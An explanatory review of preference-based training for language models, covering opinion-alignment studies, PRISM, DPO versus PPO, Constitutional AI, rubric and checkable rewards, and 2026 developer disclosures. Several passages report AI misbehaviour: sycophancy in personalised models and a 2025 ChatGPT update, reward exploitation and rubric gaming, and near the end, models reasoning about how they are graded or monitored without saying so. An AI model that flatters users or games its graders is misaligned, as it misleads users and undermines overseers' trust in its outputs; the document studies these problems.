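In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys. They compared the probabilities the models gave to each option with the answers of 60 US demographic groups, and scored how similar the two distributions were, with 1 meaning identical. On a question with four ordered options, a model that always picks the second scores 0.67 against a group that always picks the first, and a model that always picks the fourth scores 0 against that group.

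| Group | GPT-3 base model | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.708 |

The base model was closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals and people on high incomes. Santurkar and colleagues note that this matches what is known about InstructGPT's labellers, but caution that OpenAI has not published who labelled data for its commercial models. Every model represented some groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over.

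Every group's score fell, and this fall was larger than the shift between groups. Text-davinci-003 often put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent. It matched even liberals less well than the base model did, because its answers reflected the most common liberal view but not the disagreement among liberals.

The comparison with text-davinci-003 doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback, because that model had a different base. Text-davinci-001, which did start from GPT-3, also moved towards liberals relative to conservatives, but stayed slightly closer to people on low incomes. AI21's feedback-trained model still resembled its base models. So the direction of the shift depends on the developer's data and methods.

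Telling a model to answer as a member of a given group usually helped a little but did not remove the gaps between groups. The study covers only US opinion and old models, and a model's survey answers may not predict what a chatbot says in conversation. Santurkar and colleagues don't recommend training models to match the public exactly, because that would also reproduce people's prejudices.

### Fifteen hundred raters

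Most collections of human feedback contain little information about the people who gave it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recorded their backgrounds and values, and had them hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers asked for some conversations about values and some about controversies. In the opening turn, each person rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

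The main finding is that the choice of raters changes which model wins. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among US participants, while Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. The researchers also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. When only men chose, others tended to get a model they liked less. Averages could hide such losses. A group of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the US sample as a whole than a representative group of 100 did, but worse for people who were not white.

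No model suited most people. In the US sample, participants picked even the most popular model 45 per cent of the time when they saw it beside three others. Some of the variation in their choices reflects topics, formatting and refusals rather than values. The dataset is broader than its predecessors, but the participants were English-speaking online workers, so it doesn't represent the world.

PRISM compared existing models and did not train new ones on different groups' ratings. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites a study by Ali and colleagues that did this training and found that the demographic mix of raters and the handling of their disagreements changed how the model behaved.

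### Reward models for groups

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) propose sorting the comparisons into groups with similar preferences and training a reward model for each group, rather than one for all raters. They then train a single policy to maximise the score of the worst-off group. Suppose the 60 per cent score the brief, medium and detailed answers 10, 8 and 2, and the 40 per cent score them 1, 10 and 7. The lowest scores for the three answers are 1, 8 and 2, so the policy writes the medium answer.

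This protects minorities from being outvoted, but a small group that dislikes almost everything could keep the policy from improving for everyone else. The scores also have to be comparable between groups, and choices between answers don't guarantee that they are. The method still produces only one policy, which is a compromise and doesn't give each group what it wants.

Groups with different preferences are also hard to identify. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that datasets often lack the raters' identities. If each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population produces the same data as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish these cases, so keeping an anonymous label for each rater would help. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy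 Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) proposes learning, without labels, the main directions in which preferences differ.

A reward model can also estimate disagreement without data on who disagrees. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. They used Anthropic's data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25 per cent of prompts designed to get around safety training. When the researchers judged answers by the low end of the predicted range, that share fell to 13 per cent, and accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. But this method would also penalise good answers that people rate differently only because their tastes differ.

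### A model for each user

If the model knows who is asking, it can give brief answers to some users and detailed ones to others. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this with 530 of the original PRISM participants two years later. Each person talked to four versions of a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters without knowing which was which:

| Version | Chosen as best first answer | Rating compared with the standard model (0–100 scale) |
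|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, with adjustments for the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard model | 22.0% | – |
| Standard model with a description of the user in its prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from training on a diverse group, and adjusting to the individual added only about 1.5 points. The description in the prompt seems to have done badly mainly because it made the answers shorter. These results come from one personalisation method and a modest amount of data per person, so better methods may gain more.

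The two versions trained on PRISM ratings were also more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, and participants rewarded both traits. A model that adapts to each user may therefore confirm that user's views. Personalisation also requires personal data. Participants were much more comfortable with methods that used ratings or wishes they had deliberately shared than with methods that inferred their preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits.

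Many studies of personalisation rely on simulated users, but GPT-4o was a poor substitute for these participants. Given a participant's profile and conversations, it picked that person's favourite model 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

### Rules with public input

Developers can also ask the public to help write down how a model should behave. In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting principles. In 2025 OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people from several countries with its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, and changed parts of the spec.

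Written rules let people discuss a principle before it affects thousands of answers. However, Halpern and colleagues point out that somebody still has to combine people's votes on the principles and decide what to do when principles conflict. People's general principles may also differ from their choices in practice. In PRISM, the qualities people called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for preferring particular answers.

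Publishing a specification has the more modest aim of letting outsiders see how a company intends its model to behave and tell whether a behavior is deliberate or a fault. The company can still write the specification without consulting anyone, and the model may not follow it, as happened in April 2025 when an update made ChatGPT sycophantic.

### What users want and what others can demand

All of these proposals need a way to decide which preferences should count. What users want now may not be good for them. In the experiment on personal advice, people preferred a chatbot that took their side, although it made them less willing to repair a relationship. The paying customer can want something else, as in Ouyang and colleagues' example of a company that wants users to spend as long as possible on its platform.

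People other than the user also have claims on how a model behaves. A shoplifter may want good advice and even benefit from it, but the shopkeeper can reasonably object. Neither a separate reward model for shoplifters nor a perfectly personalised assistant would take that objection into account. *Position* (2026) therefore argues that developers should first set minimum requirements that no preference can override, and admit that these rule out many things people want. One objection is that someone has to choose the requirements. The paper cites an answer from earlier work, that everyone affected should negotiate them.

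People in such a negotiation would probably agree on a rule against helping shoplifters, but they would not agree on what a model should say about abortion. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three aims for questions like this. A model can set out the range of reasonable views, adopt the view a user asks for, or give each answer as often as people in a population would. The third aim suits a simulated opinion poll, but someone who asks for advice would get an answer picked at random from the population's views.

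## Which parts of the method have lasted and which have been replaced

OpenAI trained InstructGPT using labellers who ranked answers, a reward model that predicted the rankings, and PPO, which pushed the policy towards higher predicted scores. Researchers have since found substitutes for all three. Each substitute lacks some advantage of the original, and developers often use the two together.

### Removing the reward model

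PPO is expensive to run on a language model. The program has to keep the starting model, the reward model and the value function running beside the policy, which must constantly write new answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Olmo 3's developers used for its preference stage, avoids most of this work. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. With the rescaling written out, that formula is

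π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer to the prompt, far too many to add up. Rafailov and colleagues took logarithms and solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Any policy therefore implies a reward, which is high for answers that the policy has made more likely than the starting model did. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Because β ln Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, it cancels out. If the labeller preferred answer w to answer l, the loss is

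loss = −ln σ(m), where m = β ln(π(w|x) / ρ(w|x)) − β ln(π(l|x) / ρ(l|x))

This is the reward model's loss with the policy's probabilities in place of the scores. Training becomes supervised learning on stored comparisons and doesn't require generating text from the policy.

Suppose the policy can answer the request about the Moon landing in three ways, and has one adjustable number for each answer that makes it more or less likely. A labeller has preferred A, a simple explanation, to B, another request. Nobody has judged C, a lecture on rocket engines. Before training, π equals ρ, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The slope of the loss is −β × σ(−m) for A's number, the opposite for B's and zero for C's. With β = 0.5 and a step size of 1, A's number rises by 0.25 and B's falls by 0.25:

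| Answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 0.200 | 0.259 |
| B (rejected) | 0.300 | 0.236 |
| C (never judged) | 0.500 | 0.505 |

Now m is 0.25 and the loss is 0.58. The next step on this comparison will be 0.22 instead of 0.25, because the policy already partly matches the labeller's preference. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate without this weighting.

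The original DPO paper tested the method on models with up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO's. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58 per cent of the time. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also lists simpler code and more stable training among DPO's advantages.

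However, DPO can't learn from prompts that have no comparisons, whereas the third step of InstructGPT's training could. It also has no direct control over answers like C, which became more probable even though nobody had approved of it.

### DPO against PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues examined this second weakness in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). They proved that the best policy for a reward model trained on the comparisons also minimises the DPO loss, but that other policies can minimise it too. In their example, two answers start with a probability of 0.5 each and a third with 0, and the labeller prefers the first to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second answer's probability is zero. The policy could then write the third answer 90 per cent of the time, which PPO's KL penalty would prevent.

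The example is extreme, since a real language model gives every answer some probability, and the proof doesn't show that training would reach such a policy. But in a small simulation with eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that answer wasn't in the comparisons.

Xu and colleagues also trained larger models than Rafailov and colleagues had, and PPO did better than DPO. On conversations from Anthropic's 2022 data, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better 42 per cent of the time and DPO's 30 per cent, with the rest tied. The gap was much wider on CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit up to ten that passed the public tests. A supervised model with 34 billion parameters solved 15.2 per cent of the problems. PPO raised this to 22.4 per cent, while DPO lowered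 it to zero, and the DPO model wrote meaningless code.

The programming result is weak evidence about learning from human preferences, because PPO's reward came from running the programs. PPO was also hard to get working. On another set of programming problems, PPO with small batches cut the share of introductory problems solved from 38.6 to 18 per cent. With larger batches and two other adjustments, the share rose to 44.4 per cent. This sensitivity to settings may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. It is also a practical argument for DPO, since a team without the resources to tune PPO may get a better model from the simpler method.

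### Principles in place of raters

DPO still needs comparisons between answers. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI, in which a language model makes some of the comparisons by following written principles.

The method begins with a model trained only to be helpful. The model answers a harmful request, such as a request for advice on shoplifting. It then criticises its answer using a principle picked at random from a list, and rewrites it. Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers produces the model that reinforcement learning starts from. This model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a second model judges which fits a principle better.

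The judging model's probabilities for the options "A" and "B" are rescaled to sum to 1 and used as the label. If it gives A 0.6 and B 0.2, the label is 75 per cent for A and 25 per cent for B. The reward model's loss is then lowest when the model scores A higher than B by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. If the label were 100 per cent for A, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew.

Bai and colleagues used these AI comparisons only for harmlessness. The reward model still learned to score helpfulness from people's choices, and reinforcement learning worked as before. Even for harmlessness, people wrote the principles, and the judging model was trained on human text.

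AI labels are cheap, and workers don't have to read disturbing answers to produce them. A developer can change a principle and relabel everything, whereas changing the instructions for human raters means paying them to start again. But one model may repeat the same mistake across thousands of labels, while people's mistakes differ at least partly. Human raters can also flag problems the principles don't mention. The judging model may do so too, but probably less often if it misses the same problems as the policy.

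### Points for each criterion

A principle applies to many prompts. A **rubric** lists criteria for one prompt or one kind of prompt, with points for each. A grader, usually a language model, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the total becomes the reward. For the Moon landing, a simple rubric might be:

| Criterion | Points | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that people flew to the Moon and walked on it | 4 | Yes | Yes |
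| Uses words a six-year-old would know | 3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions when it happened | 1 | No | Yes |
| Contains a false statement | −5 | No | No |
| **Total** | | **7** | **5** |

OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers, works this way, with criteria written by 262 doctors. Developers can also use this kind of score to train a model. Unlike a comparison, the rubric shows why Answer 1 won. Once an expert has written it, it can be used to grade thousands of answers.

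RLHF was meant for tasks where people recognise good work but can't write down what makes it good, and writing a rubric requires them to write some of it down. Writing criteria is easier for a single prompt than for all prompts, and the grader can interpret a vague phrase that an ordinary program couldn't. But under the rubric above, an explanation earns no credit for being one that a child would enjoy. If "is enjoyable" were added, the grader would have to judge taste, which it may have learned to do from earlier human comparisons. A policy may also learn to mention every criterion, which earns points without making the answer better.

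### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can score the output without relying on opinion, by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code on tests. Training on such rewards became widely known through DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero directly from a base model, without example answers. It rewarded the model for correct results and putting its reasoning in the required format. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved on a single attempt rose from about 16 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model for this training because R1-Zero might have exploited it.

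It also replaced PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value function. The policy writes several answers to the same problem, and the advantage of each is

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the policy writes eight answers:

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
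|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A correct answer receives less credit as correct answers become more common, because a formula reduces the credit while the reward stays the same. This resembles how the people who trained MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog judged it by its earlier behaviour.

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages, and its rewards did little to discourage this. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added example answers and a reward for sticking to one language. A final stage of reinforcement learning combined checkable rewards with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The DeepSeek team later reported in *Nature* that it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of this stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead the policy to exploit them.

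Tone, advice and taste can't be checked against a correct answer. A program can check that a letter of condolence has fewer than 200 words, but not that it would comfort the recipient. The results of personal advice may take years to appear, and nobody will know what would have happened otherwise. Even in mathematics, checking the final answer doesn't show whether a student could follow the explanation. Training a model for these qualities requires people's judgements or another model that imitates those judgements.

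### What a preference measures

People may not choose between answers in the way the standard formula assumes. Christiano and colleagues' method assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Suppose a robot loses a point for every step until it reaches its charger. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the charger, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both sums are −2, so the formula predicts that people will be indifferent, although nearly everyone would choose the first clip.

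Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that people judge such clips by **regret**, or how much worse off the robot is than if it had acted as well as possible. In the second clip, the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back, so the regret is 4. In the first it is 0. The regret of a step is minus its optimal advantage, A*, which is the advantage measured against the best possible policy:

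P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(sum of A* over clip 1 − sum of A* over clip 2)

In the example, this gives σ(0 − (−4)), or 98 per cent. The team included Knox and Stone, who invented TAMER. It cites a 2022 study by some of its members in which this formula fitted people's choices better than summed reward did.

If people choose this way, standard training learns an advantage but uses it as a reward. Knox and colleagues found that this does surprisingly little harm. The best action in any situation has an optimal advantage of zero, and every other action has a negative one. The highest possible total is therefore zero, and an agent gets it by always taking the action with the highest advantage. It doesn't need to look ahead, and the discount factor doesn't change the best policy.

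Errors in the learned scores can make agents circle forever, as earlier agents did for praise. This happens when a loop of actions mistakenly earns slightly more than zero and the agent adds up future scores. An agent that only picks the highest-scoring next action does not take the loop's total into account. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which would do better from the best loop's total and whether the ideal policy ends the run. They generated all the preferences with the regret formula, so the results assume that people choose by regret and are not evidence that they do.

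### The likeness to TAMER and COACH

This account would explain why InstructGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2 were trained to maximise the score of the next reply, not the total over a conversation. From one reply to the next, that amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the score is a reward. A question that clarifies what the user wants may be worth little in itself but improve every later reply. If the score is an advantage, the rater has already allowed for the later replies.

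TAMER's discount factor was also 0, for much the same reason. Both cases rely on people to consider later consequences, and a labeller who reads two replies in isolation may not think about the next turn. The similarity holds only for whole replies, because within a reply PPO still has to estimate how each token affects a score that arrives only at the end.

COACH also treats feedback as an advantage, but measures it against the learner's current behavior. On the four-squares floor, the optimal advantage is 0 for going north and −4 for going east, however the robot behaves. For the coin-tossing robot, COACH's advantages are +2 and −2, and they change as the robot improves. North is 4 points better than east by either measure. A comparison of the two moves gives only this difference, so it can't show whether the person was judging against optimal behavior or the robot's current behavior.

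Text labellers also have less information than COACH's trainers, who watched the robot improve and could gradually praise it less. A labeller usually sees answers from a stored batch and doesn't know what the policy normally writes or how it has changed since it wrote them.

### Fresh and stored feedback

Both the answers and the judgements can be out of date:

| Method | Who writes the answers | Who judges them |
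|---|---|---|
| COACH | The current policy | A person watching live |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Earlier or unrelated models | People or models, before training |
| PPO with a fixed reward model | The current policy | A model trained on earlier judgements |
| Llama 2-Chat's repeated rounds | Recent versions of the policy | People, between rounds |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | The current policy | A program |

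Xu and colleagues used a safety dataset to test the effect of fresh answers. A model trained with DPO on the stored comparisons answered safely 71.8 per cent of the time. The researchers then ran DPO on new answers instead, written by the supervised model that DPO had started from and labelled by a reward model. Each later round started from the latest DPO model. The share of safe answers rose to 86.7 per cent after one round and 99.7 per cent after two, about the same as with PPO. But the resulting model was less helpful than the one from ordinary DPO, and PPO's model was far more helpful than either. The method also needed a reward model, which DPO was meant to remove.

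PPO constantly produces new answers, so it finds ones that a reward model trained on older judgements overrates. New human judgements can correct these mistakes, as they did for the Pong agent, but people work slowly and a training run would have to wait for them. With stored comparisons, a team has time to check the labels, and others can reuse them. Users' reactions are recent and plentiful, but the ChatGPT update of April 2025 shows the risk of training on what people like in the moment.

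### Human comparisons in 2026

Companies still collect human preferences for their leading models but disclose little about how they use these preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes paid workers who help to improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic says post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in Claude's constitution, so it uses both written principles and human choices. In describing the workers, Anthropic doesn't say how many comparisons they make, or whether it uses the comparisons to train a reward model, to train the policy directly or for something else.

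Google is equally brief. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 family, lists "human-preference data" alongside instruction and reinforcement learning data, a phrase that had already appeared in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. The summary gives no amounts and doesn't explain who supplied the preferences. It states that Google trains on users' chats with the Gemini apps, but not whether this includes their ratings of answers. The *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that rates AI developers' openness, gave the company no credit for disclosing how it acquires data, partly because Google had written "for example", which left it unclear whether its list was complete.

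It is harder to tell whether OpenAI still uses human comparisons. The training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason and follow OpenAI's policies, but doesn't mention human comparisons. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, text generated by other models, and examples of office work created with experienced professionals. Any of these could include rankings or ratings, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they do. The omission is weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped using comparisons, because the summary describes broad sources of data rather than each training step.

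Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have sometimes published more detail. DeepSeek's account of R1 describes a training process centered on problems with checkable answers that still used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness at the end. Olmo 3's training also kept a preference stage, though language models made some of the comparisons. Both models date from 2025, so they don't show what the leading open-weight developers did in 2026.

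Automatic grading has not stopped models from learning to please whatever scores them. OpenAI tracks what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored instead of only about the task. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness of being graded increased during training, and that the model didn't always put it into words, so a person reading its output wouldn't always see it.

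Google also sells preference training as a service. According to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, customers can supply prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and the model learns to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Google recommends this for subjective preferences that are hard to define with labels or to teach through example answers alone. Christiano and colleagues gave a similar reason for comparing clips in 2017.
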